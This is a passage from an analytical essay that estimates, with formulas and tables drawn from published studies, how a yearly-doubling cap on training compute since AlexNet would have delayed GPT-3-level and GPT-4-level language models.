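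A single slope explained most of the variation within the families, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest with too little text for its size. Adjusting for this imbalance raised R² to 0.95.

This is reasonable evidence for the first assumption, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It has no bearing on the second, because the methods within each family never changed. The steady trends since 2019 don't help test the second assumption either, because time horizon and compute would have followed the same two straight lines if algorithms had improved at a fixed yearly rate regardless of compute. The part of the model that matters most for s is an assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable.

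The flattening, if it is real, would also make delays longer. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. They found that the slowdown would delay reaching a one-week time horizon by two years if γ is constant, and by seven years if the curve flattens as the data suggest. Diminishing returns raise the amount of compute needed to reach a hard target, and when compute grows slowly, each further tenfold increase takes a long time.

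### Researchers as a second input

Experiments need people to think of them. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour, L, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

They set α at 0.67 and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still acts directly through training, regardless of research. Algorithmic progress changes much more. With the same numbers, it would continue at 67% of its pace under a cap of one doubling a year.

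The right weight for labour is uncertain, but 0.67 looks too high for a modern laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if laboratories spend their money where it does the most good, an input's weight equals its share of research spending. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's 2025 costs also suggest a weight below 0.67. Of the $9.7 billion total, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so labour was at most 41% of research spending.

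Over a longer period, labour seems to have mattered much more than computing. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a weight of 0.8 on labour and 0.2 on computing. Those weights are plausible for the start of the replay, because AlexNet's creators needed only two graphics cards and their time was surely worth far more than the cards.

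The table uses the equation above to convert these weights into values of s, assuming that compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year and that the cap does not affect hiring. The faster hiring rate is the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues report for the leading laboratories in recent years, which is two- to threefold growth a year.

| Weight on labour | s if staff grows 1.6-fold a year | s if staff grows 2.5-fold a year |
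|---|---|---|
| 0 (compute only) | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Two thirds | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

If labour's weight fell as laboratories bought more chips, s would have been lowest early in the replay, when researchers found the Transformer, and higher by the time of GPT-4.

The equation also assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far this is true, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek of how much compute each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. In the paper's simplest model, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute was associated with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. By that measure, the two are easy to substitute, and researchers can replace some large-scale experiments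 with careful thought.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so experiments become more expensive as those models grow. In that version the estimate is −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data support both answers, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

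The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about nine tenths of OpenAI's research and training budget that year went to things other than final training runs. The two sources probably define "training" differently, but their implied ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of nearly 30.

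### A cap on final runs or on all research

All these estimates depend heavily on whether the cap covers experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's spending in 2024 with that of two Chinese developers that had published accounts for their stock-market listings. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and training compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for trials at various sizes, generated data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending. No comparable figures exist for the years between AlexNet and GPT-3.

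A cap on the size of a single run would not affect most of this spending. In the compute-only model, if training compute doubled every year while experimental compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would not slow. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, the value that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, capability would grow at 72% of its former pace, compared with 46% if the cap slowed growth in both kinds of compute.

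Such a rule would still limit the size of each experiment, and more small experiments may be a poor substitute for a few large ones. Even so, the second model in Whitfill and Wu's study suggests that a growth cap would do little to slow discovery. The model assumes that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, the same assumption that makes compute look like a hard bottleneck for research. That number is proportional to research compute divided by the training compute of the largest models. If a cap slows growth in both equally, the number doesn't change. If it slows only the final runs, researchers can run 2.25 times as many near-frontier experiments each year, because the frontier advances more slowly.

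However, the algorithms found under a cap would suit models of the permitted size. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Google published it in 2019 after tests on small models, where it brought little visible benefit. It became important only when models grew. Researchers under a cap could have found the idea and then had no reason to keep it. Whether researchers would have found an algorithm is a separate question from how useful it is at different model sizes.

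### Would the people and the money have come?

The values of s in the table depend on the assumption that laboratories would have hired as fast under a cap as they did without one. If hiring slowed in proportion to compute, s would return to 1 whatever the weight on labour. Whitfill and colleagues think this slowdown plausible, since the same investment pays for both staff and compute.

Investment in turn depends on results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most of the laboratories' money so far has come from investors rather than customers. Under the AlexNet-anchored cap, neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT would have existed by 2023, and it's hard to believe that investors would have paid for the staff growth of the following years without them.

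Demonstrations also draw in rival researchers. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors released similar models within months, some using much less compute. With fewer striking results, more researchers would have spread their effort over ideas that did not work.

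AlexNet, the Transformer and GPT-1 all fit under the cap, so the demonstrations that first drew people to deep learning and language models would mostly have happened on time. The losses from the cap would have begun around 2019 and grown from there.

A low ceiling would also have let more people work at the frontier. In May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, the ceiling would have been 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One A100 running at a third of its peak speed could have done that much computation in under eleven days, so thousands of university groups could have trained a model as large as anyone's. Academics produced seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and six of those seven needed either very little computation or less than three times the ceiling at the time. Companies produced the other 29, so universities would probably not have replaced all of the lost industrial research, but they would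 have replaced some.

### How both studies could be right

Suppose that every published innovation rests on 20 failed attempts of about the same size. Each attempt is small enough to fit under a cap on single runs, as Barnett's figures suggest, but the number of innovations a laboratory finds still depends on how many attempts it has the compute to run, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The apparent contradiction then comes mostly from considering two different caps. A cap on single runs would leave discovery largely intact, while a cap on all research compute would slow it.

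Barnett's trend gives a rough estimate for the second case. If the compute behind a typical innovation grows 2.53-fold a year while a laboratory's total research compute doubles, the laboratory has enough compute for about a fifth fewer innovations each year than the year before. This probably overstates the decline, since researchers scaled up their experiments partly because they had the chips. At the low end of Barnett's interval, 1.86-fold a year, the number of innovations would rise slightly each year.

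The missing figure is the ratio of all research compute to the compute that appears in papers. Barnett suggests asking researchers for it. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute, then compare their results, which would directly measure the weight on each input. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

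Until somebody does this, a replay has to use a wide range for s. For a cap on single runs, s is probably between 0 and 0.3 for the algorithms up to GPT-3, with most of the loss coming from people and money the field never attracted. For a cap on all research compute, the table's range of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 is more realistic, and the upper half fits the later years better.

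## Would the same algorithms have been worth as much at a smaller scale?

Under a cap on the size of single training runs, researchers could still have found most of the algorithms behind GPT-3, but they would have used them in much smaller runs. If these algorithms save a larger multiple of compute in large runs than in small ones, researchers could have found all of them and still gained less from them.

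When loss is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, a scaling law is a straight line sloping down to the right. Some innovations shift the whole line to the left, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale. Scale-dependent innovations make the line steeper, so that factor grows with compute. The steeper line may cross the old one, and in runs smaller than the crossing point, the new algorithm does worse.

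In the formula L = a × C^(−α), shifting the line lowers a and steepening it raises α. Suppose the old method has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂. To match the new method trained with C FLOP, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

k × C^(α₂ ÷ α₁ − 1)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the saving is k at every size.

### Small Transformers and smaller LSTMs

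In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested which kind of innovation language models have benefited from. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer gave the largest saving of any single component, 1.87-fold. AdamW saved 1.67-fold compared with a simpler way of adjusting the parameters, and rotary position embedding saved 1.44-fold compared with the original Transformer's method. Different schedules for the training step size made less than 5% difference.

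The savings also overlapped. If they are multiplied together, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM, a modern Transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. When the team trained both, the Transformer needed only 7.9 times less. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, multiplying the individual savings gives a 3.55-fold saving, but the measured saving was 1.33-fold. The team suspects that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did in the network it was designed for.

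The 7.9-fold gap applies at a loss of 5.3, which even very small models can reach. At a loss of 4.4, the gap was 29-fold. The team trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, then fitted a line to each family after subtracting the 1.9 of loss that no model can remove. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. Undoing the four later changes lowered the Transformer's exponent only slightly, to 0.089. Replacing the LSTM therefore steepened the line, while the later changes mostly shifted it a little.

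Speech models show a similar difference. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers on 23,000 hours of recordings from Amazon's voice assistant. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove took 64 times more compute with an LSTM and 34 times more with a Transformer. The LSTMs were better at the smallest model sizes, so the scaling lines for the two designs did cross in speech.

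### Why the balance between parameters and text matters more in large runs

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 corrected this. Under them, model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. The 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on small models.

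Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the mistake by treating the Chinchilla formula as correct and finding the loss that Kaplan's proportions would give. The table shows the results of their formulas for three sizes of training run.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan proportions | Chinchilla proportions | Saving from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens | none |
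| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8-fold |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7-fold |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recommendations are nearly the same. They diverge as compute grows because Kaplan's parameter count rises as compute to the power 0.73, while the Chinchilla formula's rises as compute to the power 0.45. By 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's recommendation gives a model fifteen times too large for the compute and trained on too little text. The savings are approximate because the constants in this version of the formula favour text more than the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter does.

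GPT-3 was less skewed toward model size over data than Kaplan's formula recommends. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the same calculation, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens would have reached the same loss with a third of the compute.

### The 3,360-fold total and how far to trust it

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to the compute used by typical notable models of each year, to compare their results with the 22,000-fold gain extrapolated from published models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. By 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain is 3,360-fold. This is the product of 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer in Kaplan's proportions, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the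 total, counted in doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all of the period's algorithmic progress might amount to only about 20-fold.

The total is sensitive to small changes. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930. Even with both lines held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the team has data, the total becomes 485 if the difference between the LSTM's slope and the Transformer's is 25% smaller, and 35,860 if it is 25% larger.

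Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the result considerable weight but objects that it extrapolates from very small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and the slopes might not hold that far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the same kind of steepening for benchmark scores but leaves testing it to future work, for lack of suitable models at very different sizes.

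Budgets of 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, which the AlexNet-anchored ceiling would have reached in early 2017 and late 2023, require a shorter extrapolation of two to four orders of magnitude. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also provides a direct check near the lower end, using translation results from the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, did at least as well as a competing model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and roughly matched a group of competing models that used 1.2 × 10²¹. These are reductions in compute of about 20-fold and 50-fold, although not all the competing models were LSTMs.

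The fitted lines give a higher figure. Their exponents imply that an LSTM would need about 130 times as much compute to match a 2017-style Transformer trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 600 times as much to match one trained with 10²¹. The 25% test widens the first figure to a range of 50 to 470. The translation results suggest the low end of that range, but both methods indicate that the Transformer was already a very large improvement at the sizes a cap would have allowed.

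Poor tuning of the LSTM could also exaggerate the difference. The MIT team searched for good step sizes for both designs and found that one LSTM layer beat two. But it concedes that researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, and that a thorough search might find a better slope. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can be trained in parallel, like a Transformer. Across 672 training runs between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, it reached a lower loss than ordinary Transformers for the same compute. The comparison may favor the xLSTM, because the Transformer design dates from 2023 and one co-author, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM. Still, the result suggests that the shallow slope is specific to the LSTMs of the 2010s, rather than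 common to every network that reads text in order.

The total omits data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues left out published estimates of the gains from better data (up to 3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68-fold) because they judged the estimates too uncertain. Ho points out that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that improvement. He thinks better data is the likelier cause, though better data might steepen the line.

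### Progress compared with what?

When an algorithm's advantage depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Compared with LSTMs, these models become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with dense Transformers, in which the whole network processes every word, they are twice as efficient in both the first year and the last, so the yearly rate of progress is zero. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so the growing advantage over LSTMs comes entirely from larger training runs.

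The 63% also depends on how fast compute grows, which the team takes to be 4.1-fold a year. If compute growth were capped at one doubling a year, the same series would give 27%.

An estimate of when a GPT-3-level system would appear under the cap should start from GPT-3's own training compute, which already reflects the full reduction from the Transformer. Since the target is a fixed level of performance, each later innovation reduces the compute needed by the same factor whether developers reach the target in 2020 or 2030.

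Together, the later innovations save a modest 8-fold in compute, equal to three years of growth under a cap that lets compute double each year. Better proportions save 3-fold, a mixture of experts 2-fold by the MIT team's estimate, and the smaller changes at most 1.33-fold, since GPT-3 already had some of them. The 2.8-fold yearly rate from published models would give about 800-fold between May 2020 and December 2026. The 8-fold figure leaves out data, post-training and everything since 2023, so the true saving is probably larger. But much of the gap exists because the 2.8-fold rate comes from years when runs were growing fast, which increased the benefit of a few old ideas.

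The saving from the mixture of experts is the least certain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a saving of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, growing with compute. Using that figure would raise the 8-fold total to about 28-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that found a 20-fold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP. But the theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives the same exponents as for dense networks when size is counted by the parameters in use, which would mean that extra experts mainly shift the scaling curve and don't change its slope.

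### What a capped developer would have gained

The 20-fold figure for small runs understates the gain available under the cap, because it applies to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what AlexNet used. By 2017, the AlexNet-anchored ceiling would have been a thousand times the size of those runs. Multiplying the Transformer's fitted advantage by the 2.6-fold gain from other changes gives a total of about 350-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1,600-fold at 10²¹. In late 2023, a developer at the ceiling would have had nearly half the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for typical models of that year.

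Almost all of the efficiency gain would have come in one step, with the Transformer in 2017. At a constant 10¹⁹ FLOP, later changes improve compute efficiency only 2.6-fold over the following six years, or 17% a year. At 10²¹ FLOP, the Chinchilla correction raises this to about 4.8-fold, or 30% a year. Both rates are close to the 24% a year gained from newer recipes in Patel's experiment, *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

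Forethought, a research organisation, made a similar calculation from the MIT paper's earlier, larger totals. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold by 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, and the doubling time was about 13 months instead of about 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold improvement also came from the Transformer. Forethought concludes that if the designers of a limit on training runs assume that the compute needed falls threefold every year, the limit would hold back capabilities for longer than they expect.

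This conclusion is strongest for a fixed limit on training compute. If only the growth of compute were capped, developers would keep moving to larger runs, and innovations such as the Chinchilla correction would gradually become worth more.

### Ideas that look bad in small runs

An idea can also lose its value because researchers test it in a small model, see no benefit and drop it. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, call an innovation compute-independent if it helps at every size, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until training runs are large. They classed the Transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, along with multi-query attention and sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones.

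To test the classification, they trained language models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. In the table, a figure above 1 means the change saved compute, and a figure below 1 means it wasted compute.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
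| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two attention changes hurt the small model but barely hurt the larger one, as the team had predicted. But neither showed a gain, and two sizes so close together are weak evidence about a run a thousand times larger. The published losses also fit poorly with the last two rows, because in the larger model both changes ended with a slightly lower loss than the unmodified network, which by the team's own definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

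The changes classed as compute-independent didn't fit that label either, because their combined gain fell by almost half from the smaller size to the larger. If that pattern is real, these changes are worth most to a developer with a small budget.

Researchers under the cap are unlikely to have overlooked the Transformer. By the MIT team's fitted lines, it overtakes the LSTM at around 3 × 10¹² FLOP, far below the size of any practical training run, and by 10¹⁹ FLOP the difference would be obvious. At that scale the Chinchilla correction saves no compute, so they might well have overlooked it without losing anything. Once the cap allowed runs of 10²¹ FLOP, training without the correction would have taken 1.8 times as much compute for the same result, which is enough to notice.

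The cap would most threaten ideas that make models worse at every size it permits. Ho suggests in Epoch AI's newsletter that training on human ratings and training a model to reason would probably have done little for a model like GPT-2, which the cap would not have allowed until 2024, though people could have come up with both ideas while models were that small.

Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing slopes instead of single results. The AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson made a similar objection to the Chicago study, arguing that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson, who co-wrote the study, replied that the "small" experiments of leading laboratories now run on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. That is true, but the MIT team detected the Transformer's steeper slope with eight older Nvidia chips in three days. Researchers in 2017 could have run the same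 experiment, but they had less reason to try it because few people then thought of comparing algorithms by how they scaled.

Other ideas lose value as models grow, and a cap would have preserved that value. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of adjusting a network's parameters. The best cut training compute 1.4-fold relative to AdamW in models of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training models of those sizes takes about 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest runs allowed under the cap would have grown from the first figure to the second between 2013 and 2021.

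Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the best-known algorithms may favour large runs because researchers expected runs to keep growing and looked for algorithms to suit them. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have had reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Such methods could make up for part of what was lost by training at a smaller scale, but nobody has measured how much. The optimiser results give only a small example, a 1.4-fold saving, which is equivalent to about six months of growth under a cap that doubles every year.

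## When would GPT-3-level and GPT-4-level systems have arrived?

If the compute used in the largest training run had at most doubled each year since AlexNet, a GPT-3-level model would probably have arrived in 2027 or 2028, and a GPT-4-level model in 2032 or 2033. These dates and all the arrival dates that follow are previously unpublished calculations that readers can redo with a calculator.

Unlike the budget dates of January 2032 and February 2038, these arrival dates account for improvements in algorithms and data, and for the possibility that the cap would have slowed those improvements.

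### The formula

Counting in orders of magnitude turns multiplication into addition. The formula needs four quantities:

- c is the growth in training compute from AlexNet to the real model.
- a is the gain in algorithmic efficiency over the same period.
- r is the gain in algorithmic efficiency per year, now also in orders of magnitude, so a threefold gain is 0.477.
- s is the compute-tied share.

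To match the real model, developers under the cap have to cover the same distance in effective compute, c + a. Each year they gain

0.30 + (1 − s) × r + s × (a ÷ c) × 0.30

The first term is the yearly doubling of compute. The second is the algorithmic progress that would have happened anyway. The third is the progress that depends on compute: historically, each order of magnitude of compute came with a ÷ c orders of magnitude of efficiency, and this part of the progress keeps that ratio while compute grows more slowly. The wait is then

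years after September 2012 = (c + a) ÷ yearly gain

The same s can stand for two different losses: fewer discoveries, and less benefit from each discovery in small training runs.

### GPT-3, line by line

Take a threefold efficiency gain each year and s = 0.5.

- From AlexNet at the end of September 2012 to GPT-3 in late May 2020 is 7.66 years.
- c = log₁₀(3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 4.7 × 10¹⁷) = 5.82
- a = 7.66 × 0.477 = 3.65
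- The distance to cover is 5.82 + 3.65 = 9.47 orders of magnitude.
- The yearly gain is 0.301 + 0.5 × 0.477 + 0.5 × (3.65 ÷ 5.82) × 0.301 = 0.634.
- The wait is 9.47 ÷ 0.634 = 14.9 years, which ends in September 2027.

For s = 0, a quick calculation gives the same date as the formula. When GPT-3 appeared, it used about 3,300 times the permitted compute, or 3.51 orders of magnitude too much. After that, the ceiling rises by 0.301 orders of magnitude a year and the compute needed falls by 0.477, so the gap closes in 4.5 years, in December 2024.

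For GPT-4 the time is 10.45 years, c is 7.65 and a is 4.99. The table gives the calculated dates for both models.

| Efficiency gain per year | GPT-3-level, s = 0 | GPT-3-level, s = 0.5 | GPT-4-level, s = 0 | GPT-4-level, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | October 2027 | August 2029 | August 2032 | January 2035 |
| 2.1-fold | January 2026 | July 2028 | June 2030 | August 2033 |
| 3-fold | December 2024 | September 2027 | December 2028 | July 2032 |
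| 10-fold | February 2023 | March 2026 | August 2026 | September 2030 |

With s = 1, the dates are January 2032 and February 2038 in every row.

The central case is threefold a year because that lies between the estimates of Ho and colleagues (2.8-fold) and Whitfill and colleagues (3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites another estimate of about threefold, which Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The 2.1-fold rate is the annual equivalent of the 3,360-fold total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

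Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, but applying that figure to the whole period is questionable.

The tenfold rate with s = 0 produces a GPT-4-level model in August 2026, when the ceiling would be about 1/2,900 of the compute that GPT-4 used. Ho and colleagues say they found no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones just by adopting every modern improvement.

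### Why s = 1 gives back the budget date

Put s = 1 into the formula. The second term vanishes, and the yearly gain becomes

0.30 + (a ÷ c) × 0.30 = 0.30 × (c + a) ÷ c

Dividing the distance, c + a, by this gives

years = c ÷ 0.30

The algorithmic gain cancels out, leaving the budget-date formula, so the result is the same whether algorithms improved 1.5-fold or tenfold a year.

Calculating from compute alone that a doubling cap would have delayed GPT-3 until 2032 means assuming that algorithms advance only when compute does. (Assuming that algorithms never improved gives the same date, but every study of the question contradicts that assumption.) In the threefold case, efficiency would then improve only about 1.5-fold a year under the cap. Developers in January 2032 would be using methods exactly as good as OpenAI's in May 2020, despite almost twelve more years of work. That seems too pessimistic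 for a cap that doesn't restrict small experiments.

The system could have arrived even later than the budget date if weak results had kept investors and researchers away, because methods in 2032 could then have been worse than OpenAI's were in 2020. On the other hand, algorithmic progress would take time to slow down after the cap began. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, this lag would make the s = 1 date for GPT-3 about six months earlier.

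### Which values of s fit the evidence

Part of s comes from the smaller size of the training runs. If compute had never grown beyond its starting point, the formula says that algorithms would have gained (1 − s) × a instead of a. Comparing the gain at a fixed small size with the gain along the real path therefore gives a value for s:

| Comparison | Gain at a fixed small size | Gain with growing compute | Implied s |
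|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155-fold | 21,400-fold | 0.49 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, yearly rates | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.56 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20-fold | 3,360-fold | 0.63 |

These three pieces of evidence are not independent, because they all rely on the same small experiments at MIT. Forethought's comparison is the most relevant to the replay, since 10¹⁸ FLOP is only about twice the compute used to train AlexNet, but it uses an earlier version of the MIT results.

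A separate check comes from studies that held the target fixed and measured how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. If a share s of the efficiency gain comes from larger runs, the compute needed for a fixed target should fall each year by

(1 − s) × r ÷ (1 + s × a ÷ c)

orders of magnitude. With a threefold overall rate and s = 0.5, that is a saving of only 1.5-fold a year. The direct comparisons for AlexNet, GPT-2 and Megatron-LM found savings of about 1.6-fold to 2-fold, which would put s between roughly 0.25 and 0.45. This is rough, because it mixes images with text and loss with test scores. But it doesn't depend on extending the MIT lines across several orders of magnitude, and it gives a similar answer.

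The rest of s comes from lost discoveries. For a cap on single runs, the evidence from Barnett and others suggested a loss of 0 to 0.3 for the algorithms up to GPT-3. If that loss applies to the progress that remains after the effect of smaller runs, s is between 0.25 and 0.7. With a threefold yearly gain, a GPT-3-level model would arrive between early 2026 and early 2029, and a GPT-4-level model between mid-2030 and mid-2034.

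A cap on all research compute would allow fewer discoveries, and the same reasoning gives a total of about 0.5 to 0.95. A GPT-3-level model would arrive between 2027 and 2031, and a GPT-4-level model between 2032 and 2037.

The upper ends of both ranges are probably too high, because the two losses overlap. Forethought points out that finding a scale-dependent algorithm late can slow progress only a little, since the algorithm may be far more useful by the time anyone finds it.

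The savings measured on fixed targets already leave out most of the benefit of growing runs, so a calculation that uses them should include only lost discoveries in s, to avoid counting the effect of scale twice. At the AlexNet rate of 1.7-fold a year, with s between 0 and 0.3, a GPT-3-level model would arrive between January 2027 and March 2028, and a GPT-4-level model between September 2031 and March 2033. These dates are close to those for a threefold gain and s = 0.5, and this agreement is the main reason to favour dates around 2027–28 and 2032–33.

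### Was progress steady enough for this?

Algorithmic progress was almost certainly uneven, though the formula spreads it evenly over the years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the total gain it estimates, counted in orders of magnitude, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and describes long periods of small refinements between rare jumps.

The evidence for the early years is also thin. Ho and colleagues had little data from before 2017, and the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from 2014. Using only non-Transformer models, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, with an interval wide enough to include zero progress.

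How much the pace of efficiency growth before May 2020 affects GPT-3's date depends on s. At s = 0, it has no effect. If s is 0.5 and efficiency really tripled every year since 2012, developers under the cap would have had methods about 13 times less efficient than OpenAI's in May 2020. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year until then, their methods would have been 2.5 times less efficient, because there would have been less progress to lose. This smaller gap would bring GPT-3's date forward by about a year.

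For GPT-3, we can add up the later improvements instead of using a yearly rate. The 8-fold saving from later algorithms moves the budget date from January 2032 to January 2029. Better selection of training text then moves it to between late 2026 and March 2028.

This estimate may overstate the savings, because they may overlap and some of the improvements might not have appeared on time under the cap. It also understates them by leaving out post-training. The result is still close to the dates from the formula, and it doesn't assume that progress was smooth. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same list for GPT-4, because OpenAI never published how it trained the model, and outsiders don't know which of these savings it already had.

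### A cap that starts with GPT-3

Suppose instead that nobody had restricted anything until GPT-3 came out, and the ceiling had doubled every year from there. Only the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 now count. Compute grew 68-fold in that time, so c is 1.83, and with a threefold yearly gain a is 1.33. These are the calculated dates for a GPT-4-level model:

| Efficiency gain per year | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
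|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | October 2024 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| 3-fold | June 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| 10-fold | December 2023 | November 2024 | June 2026 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this cap would have delayed a model of its level by nine months to a little over three years.

The lower half of that range is more plausible for a cap on single runs. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling laws used only about a tenth of the compute this cap would have allowed for a single run, though they far exceeded the AlexNet-anchored ceiling. Researchers would still have made most of the same discoveries, and their training runs would have been large enough to benefit from them. A GPT-4-level model would probably have appeared between mid-2024 and spring 2025.

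### Why later models slip further

Under the AlexNet-anchored cap with a threefold gain and s = 0.5, a GPT-3-level model arrives 7.3 years late and a GPT-4-level model 9.4 years late. The cap multiplies the time from 2012 to each model by a nearly constant factor, about 1.9 in this case, so the GPT-3-level model takes 14.9 years instead of 7.7 and the GPT-4-level model takes 19.8 instead of 10.5. The delay therefore keeps growing for as long as the cap lasts and progress without it would have continued at the same pace. With s = 0 the two delays are 4.5 and 5.8 years, and with s = 1 they are 11.7 and 15.

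Delays are also longer for harder milestones when compute growth slows partway through. In the projection by Whitfill and colleagues, where growth slows around 2028, AI that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is shorter for the easier milestone because more of the progress toward it happens before the slowdown.

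### Which assumptions matter most

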